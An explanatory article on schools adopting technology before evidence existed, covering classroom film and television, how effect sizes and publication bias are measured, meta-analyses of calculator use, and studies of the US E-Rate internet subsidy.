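# Educational technology adopted before the evidence, from calculators to generative AI

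## How schools adopt technology and how its effects are measured

Educational technology means the devices, networks and software that schools use in teaching, from the film projectors of the 1920s to calculators, laptops and chatbots. School systems have often adopted a new technology before anyone had tested whether students learn more with it. Sometimes a ministry or school board bought the technology, and sometimes students brought it to school themselves. This section describes how such adoption affects learning and how those effects can be measured.

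Adopting technology "without evidence" can mean several things. Nobody may have studied the technology, which is usual when it is new. Studies may exist but be weak because they ran for only three weeks, covered only two classes, or compared keen volunteers with everyone else. Or the research may be good, but the school uses the technology differently from how it was studied. For example, a trial in which trained teachers used a program for ninety minutes a week is weak evidence for just handing out passwords. Technology adopted without evidence may still work, and some effects can be measured only once many schools use it, but nobody can say at the time of purchase how much students will learn from it.

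### Film, radio and television

In November 1922 the inventor Thomas Edison told *McClure's* magazine that the motion picture would in a few years "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of text-books in our schools". He said schoolbooks were about 2% efficient and film could reach 100%. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces similar forecasts back to 1911, many of them from interviews that promoted Edison's home projector. He planned to rent films to schools at eight dollars a week. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the two percentages "bogus" in an article that Stuff republished. Reich also says he has never come across a school system that rapidly adopted a digital technology and saw durable benefits. Even *The Educational Screen*, a magazine for people who wanted films in schools, dismissed Edison's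 earlier talk of replacing textbooks as a "pompous absurdity". By 1925 Edison was complaining that educators had failed to respond, and in the same interview he predicted that textbooks would last only another ten years.

Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford, opened a chapter of *Teachers and Machines* (1986) with the 1922 prediction. He traced the use of film, radio, television and desktop computers in American classrooms and found the same hope behind all of them, that students would learn more with no extra effort from the teacher. His later essay, *Computers Meet Classroom*, describes the usual sequence. Promoters promise a revolution, a few machines reach a few classrooms, teachers tire of how hard the machines are to access, academics measure small effects on learning, reformers blame the teachers, and then someone invents another technology.

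Television received the most funding. According to an essay published by History Cooperative, the US government reserved 242 channels for noncommercial educational use in 1952, the Ford Foundation spent more than $2.5 million on classroom television that decade, and by 1967 one Pittsburgh station was offering lessons to 800,000 pupils. Teachers had little say, and most responded by leaving the set off. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, voted unanimously against television as a substitute for ordinary teaching, and Cuban wrote that promoters had "hurled" the medium at teachers (quoted on the blog Hack Education, 2015).

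Reformers usually blamed a shortage of equipment and training when teachers made little use of new technology. Cuban (1996) disagreed in *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers*. Administrators decided what to buy, but teachers decided what to use, and teachers with thirty children in a class wanted to know whether they could learn a device quickly, whether it would break, whether it would work for more than one lesson, and whether the class would get out of hand. The overhead projector, the photocopier and the video recorder met these tests, while film, radio and broadcast television mostly did not. This history is good evidence that teachers don't dislike machines as such, but it is a weaker basis for predicting which technologies will fail. Reich (2014), in *Three Lessons from the History of Education Technology*, warned against using it to make such predictions, since some inventions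 do succeed after a long run of failures.

Low use also leaves open how much pupils learned. Those who did watch may have learned a great deal. To find out, researchers have to compare them with pupils who did not watch and measure the difference in learning.

### Effect size

Tests use different scales, so a gain of five points may be trivial on one and enormous on another. Researchers get round this by dividing the gain by the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how spread out the results are. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. The result of the division is the effect size:

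effect size = (average with the technology − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

*Reporting*, a training module from the US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, shows how to calculate an effect size. Its example is Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for first-graders who struggle with reading. On a task about the sounds in words, the tutored children averaged 6.64 and the comparison children 5.58, a difference of 1.06 points. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation (SD) of about 2.5, with a slight correction for the small number of children, gives an effect size of 0.41 SD.

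An effect size is easier to picture as a change in an average student's percentile rank. A student at the 50th percentile scores higher than half of the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, adding the effect size to that student's score gives a new percentile, equal to the share of the curve below the new score. A gain of 0.03 SD moves the student to about the 51st percentile, past roughly a dozen students in a thousand. A gain of 0.2 SD moves the student to the 58th percentile, and 0.47 SD to the 68th. The same gain produces a smaller change in rank for students who start near the edges of the curve, where there are fewer students to pass. For example, 0.2 SD moves a student from the 10th percentile only to about the 14th.

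The Reading Recovery figure would take an average child to the 66th percentile, but the study had only 74 children and the difference was not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 74 children, luck in who ended up in which group can easily account for a gap of that size. Readers therefore need to know the number of students to judge an effect size.

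### What makes a comparison fair

Students learn over a year whatever their school buys, so a rise in scores after a purchase is little evidence that the technology helped. Comparing schools that bought a technology with schools that did not is only slightly better, because the schools that bought it may be richer or have more energetic head teachers.

A randomised trial removes such differences by letting chance decide who gets the technology. A district with money to equip 30 of its 60 schools with tablets could choose the 30 by lot, then compare their mathematics scores in June with those of the other 30. Without a lottery, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which a rule or accident of policy creates similarly comparable groups. If a government pays for laptops only in schools where at least 40% of pupils are poor, schools at 39% and 41% are probably much alike, except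 that those at 41% have the laptops. Either design, done well, is a causal study, meaning that it separates the effect of the technology from the other differences between the groups.

The classroom television studies show how much depends on the comparison group. Washington County in Maryland began transmitting lessons in 1956, and within three years its rural schools, which had trailed the urban ones by a quarter to half a grade, caught up. Suppes and Searle (1976), in *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television, and Computers*, report this as a striking finding, and it may well be one, but the urban pupils were part of the same television system, so comparing the two groups can't show how rural pupils would have done without it. In Pittsburgh, fifth-graders had televised lessons in arithmetic, reading and French. According to the Ford Foundation's own report, no very exact comparison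 with conventional classes was possible there, but results varied widely among similar classes with the same broadcasts, apparently depending on how well the classroom teacher followed them up.

A larger national programme compared television pupils with others of equal ability. According to the History Cooperative essay, 68 of its 110 comparisons favoured television and 42 favoured ordinary teaching, but only 38 of the differences were statistically significant, 29 for television and 9 against. The totals imply an average of about 130 television pupils and 115 others per comparison. Comparisons of that size reliably detect a difference of about 0.36 SD but usually miss one of 0.1 SD, unless the researchers adjust for earlier scores. A simple trial needs about 400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, and more if it assigns whole classes.

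The best-known summary of the television research is a count of 421 comparisons that Suppes and Searle reproduce from a 1967 review. There was no significant difference in 308 of them, while television did better in 63 and ordinary teaching in 50. Reviewers concluded that television could teach about as well as a teacher, which is fair if "about as well" allows for modest gains or losses that small studies could not detect. Such a count ignores the size of each result, which a meta-analysis takes into account. For example, a researcher who finds twelve trials of spelling software combines the twelve effect sizes into one average, giving more weight to the more precise trials.

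Radio had less to go on. Suppes and Searle cite a survey that turned up 13 experiments, ten of them published before 1947.

The television studies had another problem, which has persisted in research on later technologies. To keep the comparison clean, researchers often made the televised and live lessons as similar as they could, so it is unsurprising that pupils learned similar amounts from both. The studies also tested television as a replacement for the lesson, while ordinary schools mostly used it as an optional extra when a teacher wanted to liven up a topic. The 421 comparisons therefore provided little evidence about typical use, meaning how much and in what way ordinary classes actually use a product.

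### Results that nobody publishes

A meta-analysis can only combine the studies its author can find. Publication bias arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. If five teams test a spelling program and only the two with good results publish, readers of the journals will think the program works better than it does. Adding more published studies makes the average look more precise without removing the bias.

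*Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (Texas Center for Learning Disabilities, 2017) summarises a review of 81 meta-analyses in which published studies reported effects 0.18 SD larger, on average, than unpublished ones. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* (Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger, 2021) points to a wider gap. The average effect is 0.40 SD across some eight hundred meta-analyses in education, but 0.06 SD in large randomised trials whose researchers registered their plans in advance and whose funders required them to publish whatever they found. Publication bias explains only part of that gap, because the meta-analyses also include weaker designs and tests written to match the lessons. Of 110 recent meta-analyses in two leading journals, Ropovik and colleagues found only four that based their conclusions on figures corrected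 for publication bias.

Publication bias is worse in some areas of research than in others. For *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) searched trial registries and funders' records and emailed researchers to find missing trials of one cheap intervention, sending parents texts, calls or app messages about their children's schooling. Of 82 trials, 24 had never been written up. For test scores, they estimate that researchers write up 87% of significant results and 75% of insignificant ones, which is a mild bias. After correction, the average effect was still positive, at 0.05 SD.

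An effect of 0.2 SD, which psychology textbooks call small, is very good in schools. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects in randomised trials of education programmes, measured on standardised tests, were below 0.05 SD, and this figure does not account for unpublished failures. A technology that raises scores by 0.1 SD at low cost may therefore be worth having, and an advertised effect of 0.8 SD is a reason to check who wrote the test.

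### Work done with the tool and tests taken without it

Even a large, well-run trial can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In a hypothetical mathematics class, students get an app in January that shows the steps of any problem and fills them in on request. Their average homework mark rises from 65 to 81, a gain of 16 marks, or one standard deviation. In June they sit an exam without the app and average 58, the same as a parallel class that never had it.

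The homework marks are real, but they measure assisted performance, which is how well students do with the tool. The exam is an unassisted test, taken without the tool, so it shows what students have learned. In this case, they learned no more than the other class. A study that ended in May and used homework marks as its outcome would have reported that the tool was a success.

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance well before there were apps. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of research and concludes that performance during instruction is often an unreliable guide to lasting learning. Early experiments on animals and on motor skills also showed that learning can take place while performance hardly changes. Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* made a similar distinction between what people can do with a computer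 and what stays with them afterwards. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to chatbots and other systems that produce text, code or images.

Whether students should be tested with a tool depends on what the school means to teach. A course in spreadsheets should include an exam with a spreadsheet open, since a bookkeeper will have one at work. But if a school wants students to write an argument or solve an equation for themselves, assisted work does not show that they can. The timing of an unassisted test also matters. A quiz the next morning mostly measures what students have not yet had time to forget, so a trial that ends there does not show what they will know by the summer.

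## Calculators in mathematics lessons

Schools encountered the gap between assisted and unassisted work half a century ago, when pupils got cheap pocket calculators. A child with a calculator can find 38 × 47 without knowing how to multiply, so a correct answer no longer shows that the child can multiply. Many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic, and researchers set out to check. By 2000 they had produced more than 120 studies of how calculators affect students, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tennessee.

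Calculators are therefore an imperfect example of adoption without evidence. Teachers' leaders recommended them before there was much research, but over the next decade studies accumulated faster than calculators spread through classrooms.

### Early recommendations and slow uptake

In 1974, the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) encouraged teachers to use calculators in class. A basic model then cost nearly $50, so few homes and very few classrooms had one. In 1976, Marilyn Suydam, a specialist in mathematics education at Ohio State University, surveyed the research and found 24 studies. Most were poorly designed, with few pupils and short periods of use.

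Manufacturers took an interest early. MCATA's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection for mathematics teachers in Alberta, Canada, opens with the proceedings of a symposium sponsored by Rockwell International, which then made calculators. It also contains an editorial headed "Computational Skill is Passé" and an article for calculator buyers.

In April 1980 NCTM went further with *An Agenda for Action*, its recommendations for the new decade, which Suydam (1981) quotes at length in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*. NCTM wanted all students to have calculators throughout their school mathematics, and teachers to use them for exploring ideas as well as checking sums. Its condition was that a significant part of teaching in the early grades should go on without calculators, so that children learned number concepts and skills directly.

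In a 1979 survey that Suydam reports, 88% of parents and school board members and 67% of educators thought children should learn the written methods before using a calculator. Half of the educators would have allowed calculators in tests, compared with 22% of the parents and board members. Answers depended on the wording of the question. When a researcher in Florida asked parents about calculators in elementary school, 13% were in favour of "unrestricted" use, but 83% accepted "regulated" use. The main objection, then, was to children using calculators too early or in place of written work.

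Many teachers who approved of calculators did not use them in lessons. Of 194 teachers interviewed in Missouri in 1979, 84% said children should have calculators available at school, but only 35% had used them in mathematics lessons. Use ranged from 14% of teachers in the primary grades to 62% in senior high school. About 43% of the teachers expected pupils to get worse at calculating. By 1982, according to Suydam, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let students use calculators in mathematics lessons. In a national assessment a few years earlier, though, 75% of nine-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned or had access to a calculator.

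Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, describe much the same pattern in England. By 1978, most examination boards allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. In 1982 the Cockcroft Committee, a government inquiry into mathematics teaching, concluded from mostly American research that calculators did not harm basic arithmetic, and it asked the boards to let all pupils use them by 1985. The committee also found that many teachers, even in secondary schools, were resisting calculators. A study of 19 countries at about that time found that calculators had had a negligible influence on mathematics teaching. Ten years later one English writer called the calculator "A Failed Revolution", meaning that the revolution had never taken place.

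American mathematics educators kept pressing for calculators in class. In 1988 Anthony Ralston, who chaired a national task force on the curriculum, told NCTM's annual meeting that there was as much "knowing through doing" with a calculator as with a pencil (Education Week, 1988). By February 1991 NCTM was recommending calculators at every grade level for classwork, homework and tests, a position set out in *Calculator Use and Incorporation in the Mathematics Classroom*. Ellington describes graphing calculators, which can draw the curve of an equation, as the norm in high schools by the end of the century.

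### What short studies could show

By 1982 Suydam had about 150 studies to summarise. Of these, 75 compared the achievement of students who did and did not use calculators in otherwise ordinary lessons. She counted 79% as favourable, meaning that the calculator group scored at least as high as the other group. In her earlier reviews she had noted that about two thirds of researchers took the calculators away for the test, which means that much of this evidence came from tests taken without them.

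But "as high or higher" counts every study that found no significant difference as favourable. *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, which was typical in scale, followed 171 sixth-graders in six classes for nine weeks, 113 of them with calculators and 58 with pencil and paper. Like many of the television studies, it was too small to detect modest effects. In a simple comparison, groups of that size reliably reveal only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. Calculators could have helped or harmed achievement more than most education programmes do, and a study like this would probably have missed the effect.

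Another 33 studies in Suydam's count combined calculators with special teaching materials. None found harm, and about half found significant gains. Since the calculator classes also had different lessons, nobody can tell whether the calculators or the lessons produced the gains.

Other reviewers covered the same literature. In *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980), Roberts reviewed 34 studies and found support for gains in computation, especially where students could also use calculators in the test, but very little for gains in understanding. In 1981, Rabe counted 14 studies with significant results in favour of calculators and two against. Neubauer disagreed with the other reviewers in 1982 and, after looking at five studies and nine analyses of standardised test scores, wanted calculators kept out of elementary schools. Many of the same studies appear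 in several of these reviews, so the reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The more serious gap was duration, as *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* lasted only 25 school days. Its pupils were sixth-graders who had presumably spent years doing arithmetic on paper, so it tested how calculators affect children who can already calculate. Parents were worried about children who would have a calculator from the start and might never practise enough to learn. Small yearly effects can also add up. A study of 170 children would not detect a loss or gain of 0.04 SD a year from using calculators, but after six years the effect could reach 0.24 SD, which is large by the standards of education research.

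### Two meta-analyses

Ray Hembree tried to learn more from these studies by combining them. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, Hembree (1984) gathered 79 research reports from 1969 to 1982 and calculated 529 effect sizes. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a 1986 journal article that became the standard reference on calculators.

Each effect size compared students who had used calculators with students who had studied the same mathematics without them. Hembree grouped the effects by grade, student ability and type of skill, then averaged each group and calculated how far chance might have moved the average. He also separated the results of tests taken with calculators from those of tests taken without them, so his study distinguished assisted performance from learning.

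On tests without calculators, students of average ability improved in both plain exercises and problem solving with paper and pencil, except in grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Students of high and low ability neither gained nor lost on these tests, and calculators made no significant difference to anyone's grasp of mathematical concepts. The studies covered grades 3 to 9 best and included very few children in the first years of school.

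Ellington repeated the analysis with 53 studies from 1984 to June 2000, which gave her 307 effect sizes. The table compares her results with Hembree's.

| | Tests with a calculator | Tests without a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree, studies from 1969 to 1982 | Students of low and average ability did better in computation and problem solving; students of high ability did better only in problem solving | Average students improved in both, except for computation in Grade 4; students of low and high ability showed no change |
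| Ellington, studies from 1984 to 2000 | Students of all grades and abilities did better in both | Problem solving improved in all grades; paper-and-pencil skills improved for low-ability students and for average students in high school, with no change for the others |

As expected, students with calculators got more answers right on tests that allowed them. The right-hand column matters more for the argument about arithmetic, and there both studies found that calculators did no general harm and that average students got better at problem solving. But for written calculation, Hembree found that average students improved and weak students did not, while Ellington found gains for weak students and no change for average students below high school. Teaching may have changed between the two periods, or the patterns may partly be chance. Either way, these patterns are a poor basis for deciding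 which students should have calculators.

The Grade 4 result calls for similar caution. Even if calculators made no difference in any of ten grades, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one grade showed statistically significant harm. Brian Smith's later, smaller meta-analysis of 24 studies found no significant effect on achievement in grades 4 to 6, and Ellington found no harm to average students in any grade below high school. But the Grade 4 result is what one would expect if calculators do most damage while children are still learning to multiply and divide on paper. Cavanagh (2008), in *Use of Calculators*, reported on an experiment in elementary schools by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz of Vanderbilt University. Calculators made no difference to children who knew their multiplication well, but children who struggled with it did worse after using them. The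 children most at risk may therefore be those who haven't yet learned the skill that the calculator performs, whatever their grade. Hembree and Dessart took the Grade 4 finding as a reminder that calculators, though generally useful, don't suit every occasion or subject.

Publication bias is probably a smaller problem here than in many meta-analyses. Most of Hembree's sources were doctoral dissertations, which students have to write up whatever they find. Ellington cites a comparison of eleven meta-analyses in which results in journals leaned towards the researchers' favoured hypothesis by a third of a standard deviation more than results in theses did. She also calculated how many missing studies with no effect it would take to make an average trivial:

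missing studies = number of studies × (average effect − trivial effect) ÷ trivial effect

Suppose 20 studies find an average effect of 0.3 SD, and a researcher regards 0.1 SD as trivial. It would take 40 unseen studies with an effect of zero to lower the average to 0.1 SD. The formula is reassuring only if the missing studies average zero. If some of them found harm, fewer would be enough.

Neither thesis could fill the gap in evidence on long-term effects. Ellington had little data on whether students kept their skills after the lessons ended, so her results on that point were not statistically significant. She had too little data to analyse whether students could apply the skills in new situations.

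### The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's 11 studies

The US president set up the National Mathematics Advisory Panel in 2006 and told it to rely on the best available scientific evidence. Its report, *Foundations for Success* (2008), gave a less positive assessment of calculators. The Panel found only 11 studies rigorous enough to use, all but one of them at least 20 years old. These studies showed that calculators had limited or no impact on calculation, problem solving or conceptual understanding over periods of up to a year. The Panel added that the studies did not show the effects of using calculators for several years from an early age, which researchers had not adequately investigated.

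Hembree, Ellington and the Panel all found that using a calculator for several weeks or months does not generally harm students' arithmetic. They disagree about whether calculators help, and much of that disagreement comes from which studies they included.

Hembree and Ellington included nearly every study they could find, while the Panel kept only the 11 with the strongest designs. Almost all of those 11 dated from before 1988, so they can have included hardly any of the later research in Ellington's collection, which ran to 2000. The later studies that were left out either did not meet the Panel's standard or were outside its search.

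The number of studies also affects the conclusion. If every study had 170 students in two equal groups, the margin of error would be about ±0.09 SD for an average of 11 studies and about ±0.03 SD for an average of 79. (Real margins are wider, because researchers assigned whole classes and because true effects vary from place to place.) With a true gain of 0.06 SD, a reviewer who pooled all 79 studies would accurately report an improvement, and one who pooled only the best 11 would accurately report little or no effect. But small biases would also show up in the larger pool. If keener teachers tended to end up with the calculator classes and raised scores by 0.06 SD, the 79 studies would show that as an improvement too.

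For a parent who wants to know whether calculators improve children's written arithmetic, the Panel's answer is the safer one, because the extra studies add precision without removing that kind of bias. The Panel's warning about possible harm is less well supported. Algebra teachers it surveyed named calculator use in earlier grades as one of their concerns, and the Panel warned that fluency would suffer "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity", meaning quick and effortless recall. That is true almost by definition, and leaves open whether calculators do impede it. The Panel also advised against calculators on test questions meant to measure computation, which is good measurement practice whether or not calculators help children learn.

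Texas Instruments, which makes calculators, was one of five donors to the Panel's work, but the Panel did not endorse calculators.

### Projects that lasted for years

A few researchers tried calculators from the start of school. In 1986 Hilary Shuard began directing a curriculum project in English primary schools that included the Calculator-Aware Number (CAN) project. Children had calculators to explore with from the age of six, and their teachers did not teach the standard written methods, which was close to what worried parents feared. Janet Duffin, who evaluated the project, reported that many children met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual, and that their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use.

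An evaluator's impressions of enthusiastic schools are weak evidence on their own. Kenneth Ruthven and colleagues later compared pupils who had taken part in CAN with pupils who had not. Cambridge Mathematics' research summary *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics learning?* (2017) reports that CAN had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results. CAN pupils were more likely to calculate in their heads than to use a calculator, and they tended to choose more efficient methods.

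A similar project ran in Australia from 1990 to 1994, with a better design because the researchers planned from the start to assess the children and compare them with classes that had no calculators. Children who had used calculators for a long time showed a better understanding of number, especially place value, the idea that the 4 in 47 stands for forty.

These results are strong evidence against the prediction that early calculator use must ruin arithmetic. Children who had calculators for years, in some cases with no lessons in the written methods, did about as well as others or a little better. The results are less useful for predicting what would happen if every school simply bought calculators. In both projects, researchers tested a new way of teaching number that included calculators, in a limited number of schools that had agreed to take part. Teachers had support and changed much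 of how they taught, moving to more open-ended lessons. Foxman and Duffin point out that it is unreasonable to publish such findings and expect other schools to reproduce them without the same help.

Both sides of the argument have used comparisons between countries, which also cover many years of calculator use. In a 1991 study of 13-year-olds in 20 countries, Switzerland and South Korea, which kept calculators out of class until late in secondary school, did very well, while England and the United States, which had liberal calculator policies, had low scores on number questions. But France and the Soviet Union also scored well without any ban. Foxman and Duffin conclude that there was little or no correlation between a country's calculator use and its results.

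English policy let primary teachers use calculators, but they mostly did not. Within Britain, higher-scoring pupils tended to have more experience with calculators, though this may only be because better-off families were more likely to own one. England's scores in number were already low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in its schools.

### England's tests for 11-year-olds

England had withdrawn calculators from some national test papers by 1997. From 2014 it banned them from every mathematics paper for 11-year-olds, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *The calculator in maths curriculum* describes. At 16, however, pupils could use one for at least half of their mathematics examination. Anne Watson of Oxford University called the new policy retrogressive, arguing that students who regularly use calculators in lessons do at least as well in tests without them, and that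 calculators help with problem solving.

Her reading of the research is fair for short periods of use, but it doesn't show that calculators should be allowed in the test. Banning them from an arithmetic paper is a reasonable way to find out whether pupils can do arithmetic. However, schools may then drop calculators from lessons as well. Inspectors had seen this by 1982 in English secondary schools, where teachers often assumed that a ban in the examination applied to the whole course.

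The Chartered College's article, published three years after the change, reports objections to it but no study of its effects. Such a study would be difficult because every school lost calculators from the tests at once and the tests were also new, so a change in scores could have had several causes. If the government had made the change in some areas a year or two before others, researchers could have compared pupils in both on the same written arithmetic paper and the same set of problems. More generally, Cambridge Mathematics notes that national policies have often limited research on early calculator use.

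In 2018 the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds and reviews education research in England, published a review of the evidence on teaching mathematics to pupils aged 9 to 14. The review, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), drew on 66 meta-analyses of more than 3,000 studies. As quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, it found that calculators had a positive effect on calculation skills when they were an integral part of both teaching and testing, and a small positive effect on problem solving. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as high. In the EEF's announcement, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, its chief executive, Kevan Collins, said that calculators could boost pupils' fluency and understanding if teachers used them thoughtfully.

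That rating is hard to reconcile with the Panel's 11 ageing studies. Hodgen and colleagues worked mainly from existing meta-analyses and did not screen the original experiments, so any weakness that earlier reviewers had let through would remain. Their main finding also concerns students who had calculators in the test, so some of the gain is bound to reflect the calculator's help during the test. They add that calculators can be very effective for developing written and mental skills when teachers combine them with other methods of calculation, which is close to what CAN's teachers had tried to do.

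The reviewers advised that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary students should have freer access. This advice is sensible and close to what NCTM recommended in 1980. The research supports general caution with younger children better than it supports any particular frequency of use. In the typical experiment Roberts described, one group had calculators in its lessons and the other had none. To find out whether three days a week is better than five, researchers would have to compare classes that differ only in how often they use calculators.

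## Subsidised internet connections for schools

The US federal government began subsidising schools' internet connections in 1998 through the E-Rate, which covers much of the cost and still pays out roughly $2.5 billion a year. Researchers have found that it put many more classrooms online, but little sign that it raised test scores. Results from other countries vary more. School broadband seems to have lowered exam results in Portugal, while school internet access in Peru brought gains that grew for at least five years.

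### How the E-Rate works

Congress created the E-Rate in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement* (Gorman, 2003) attributes the programme to claims that the internet would revolutionise education and that students in unconnected schools would be left behind. In 1997 the education secretary, Richard Riley, said the programme "must show that it really makes a difference in the classroom" by helping students learn the basics to high standards. Nobody could have known whether it would, because there was very little experience to study. Only 3% of public school classrooms had internet access in 1994, and 15% in 1996.

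The E-Rate pays part of a school's bill for phone and internet service and for the wiring and network equipment inside the building. It does not cover computers, software or teaching materials. A charge on long-distance phone services originally funded it, up to $2.25 billion a year. For comparison, public schools spent about $3.3 billion on all computing in 1999.

The discount rises with the share of pupils who qualify for free or cheap school lunches, a common American measure of poverty in schools. The table shows the original discounts, which *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Goolsbee and Guryan, 2002) lists alongside figures for California from before the programme began.

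| Pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches | Discount, urban schools | Discount, rural schools | Connected classrooms per 100 teachers, California, 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 20% | 25% | 45 |
| 1–19% | 40% | 50% | 21 |
| 20–34% | 50% | 60% | 14 |
| 35–49% | 60% | 70% | 15 |
| 50–74% | 80% | 80% | 12 |
| 75–100% | 90% | 90% | 8 |

With an 80% discount, for example, the Desert Sands district is paying $200,000 for a $1 million network upgrade, according to LA School Report.

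By 1999, 63% of American classrooms were online. But the share had already grown fivefold between 1994 and 1996, before there was any subsidy, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the E-Rate contributed.

### California, 1996 to 2000

Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan, economists at the University of Chicago, studied all of California's roughly 8,000 public schools. They chose the state because it was already recording each school's technology before the E-Rate started, according to Chicago Booth's *Closing the Digital Divide*. They matched the number of classrooms with internet access in each school each year to the school's E-Rate applications.

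They had to separate the subsidy from the general rush to get online, and from the differences between rich and poor schools. They did so by looking at how many classrooms each school added in a year:

classrooms added = β × subsidy rate + the school's usual pace + the statewide change that year + an allowance for poverty

The subsidy rate was zero everywhere until 1998, when it jumped to 90% for some schools and 20% for others. The coefficient β measures how much more the schools with larger discounts sped up their internet connections. For example, two schools might each have been connecting two classrooms a year before 1998. If the one with a 40% discount then connected three a year and the one with a 90% discount connected seven, the extra 50 points of discount would account for four more classrooms a year, or 0.8 for every ten points. Goolsbee and Guryan found almost exactly this effect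 among schools that applied for the subsidy.

But districts could choose which schools to include in an application, and a richer school could get a bigger discount by applying alongside poorer ones. The schools that applied might therefore have been unusual in other ways. To check, the two economists included every school, whether or not it had applied, and assigned each the discount it would have received if every school in its district had joined the application. The effect fell to about 0.5 classrooms for every ten points and was borderline statistically significant. They expected a lower figure, because this method assigns a discount to schools that never received one.

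By 2000–01 the average school that applied for the E-Rate subsidy had 24.4 connected classrooms. Goolsbee and Guryan first estimated that it would have had 14.7 without the subsidy, and that the E-Rate had therefore raised the number by 66% and brought connections forward by nearly four years. Their published paper (2006) put the increase in connected classrooms per teacher at about 68%. Before the programme, the richest schools had almost 50% more connected classrooms per teacher than the poorest, but by 2000 some of the poorer groups had overtaken them.

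They then applied the same method to Stanford Achievement Test results in mathematics, reading and science, allowing a year for a new connection to have an effect. The best estimate was that a 90% subsidy raised a school's average mathematics score by 0.18 points. School averages had a standard deviation of 39.6 points, so this is a negligible effect of about 0.005 SD.

The margin of error on that estimate runs from a loss of about 3 points a year to a gain of about 3.4, or roughly 0.08 SD either way. The study therefore rules out large gains in mathematics, but not the small annual gains that count as respectable in education research. At least two of the roughly 30 estimates in Goolsbee and Guryan's table differ significantly from zero by the usual convention, although they wrote that none did. Both are negative. One implies that a 90% subsidy reduced the share of pupils scoring above the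 state's 25th percentile in mathematics by about two percentage points a year. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 30, so this is weak evidence of harm.

The study also ended when schools had had subsidised connections for three years at most, and only a third of American teachers said they felt well prepared to use computers and the internet. The data recorded whether a classroom had a connection, but not how fast it was or whether anyone used it. A test of mathematics, reading and science would miss other benefits, such as better-researched essays or skill in searching for information and judging websites. Guryan suggested pilot programmes to find out which schools used the internet well and what their teachers needed to know, but by then about two thirds of California's classrooms were already online.

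### Texas, North Carolina and Florida

Later American studies covered longer periods and faster connections. In *Rationalizing the E-Rate*, Ward found few, if any, improvements in achievement at Texas high schools between 1994 and 2003. He also found two side effects of the grants that complicate the comparison. Districts moved experienced teachers towards the schools that received grants, which could have raised results there regardless of the internet connection. The grants also changed which students took college entrance exams, so Ward warns that average scores can mislead. If a school persuades more of its weaker students to take the exam, its average falls even though nobody has learned less.

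That warning applies to the study of North Carolina, which used scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam. Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten (2019), in *The educational impact of broadband subsidies for schools under E-rate*, examined all the state's public high schools from 2000 to 2013 and found no gain in scores linked to the level of subsidy. Thirteen years should be long enough for teachers to get used to the internet. But if the subsidy led more students to take the exam, as in Texas, the change in who took it could have hidden a modest improvement.

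Hazlett and colleagues add that in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the E-Rate, raised the annual subsidy to $4 billion, citing the experience of one North Carolina school district. In practice the programme has paid out between $2.5 billion and $3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program* (2026).

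The most detailed study is *Do Broadband Subsidies for Schools Improve Students' Performance?* (Tecza, Wallsten and Lee, 2023), which followed 3,112 Florida schools from 2016–17 to 2018–19. It compared each school's scores on the state's 100-point rating in years when the school received more E-Rate money per pupil with its scores in years when it received less. An extra $100 per pupil for internet service was associated with a fall of less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant. Money for equipment inside the building made no difference either.

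Middle schools scored slightly lower in years with more money for internet service. A typical difference in that funding among these schools was about $35 per pupil, which corresponds to a drop in scores of half a point, or 0.05 SD. Tecza and colleagues produced 58 results for internet service across all the school types and subjects they tried, of which 42 were not significant, 12 were negative and four were positive. Twelve negative results are more than chance would usually produce in 58 independent tests, but these tests are far from independent because many used the same pupils' scores.

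By 2016 nearly every school was online, so a school with a larger subsidy may simply have had a more expensive connection. NPR's *No internet, no screen time?* describes an Alaskan district that has only one internet provider and spends more than half a million dollars a year to connect six schools with fewer than 400 students in total. Its pupils see the same web pages as pupils in a city where the service costs a tenth as much. The Florida results are therefore good evidence that extra subsidy does little for schools already online, but much weaker evidence about what a school gains from getting connected.

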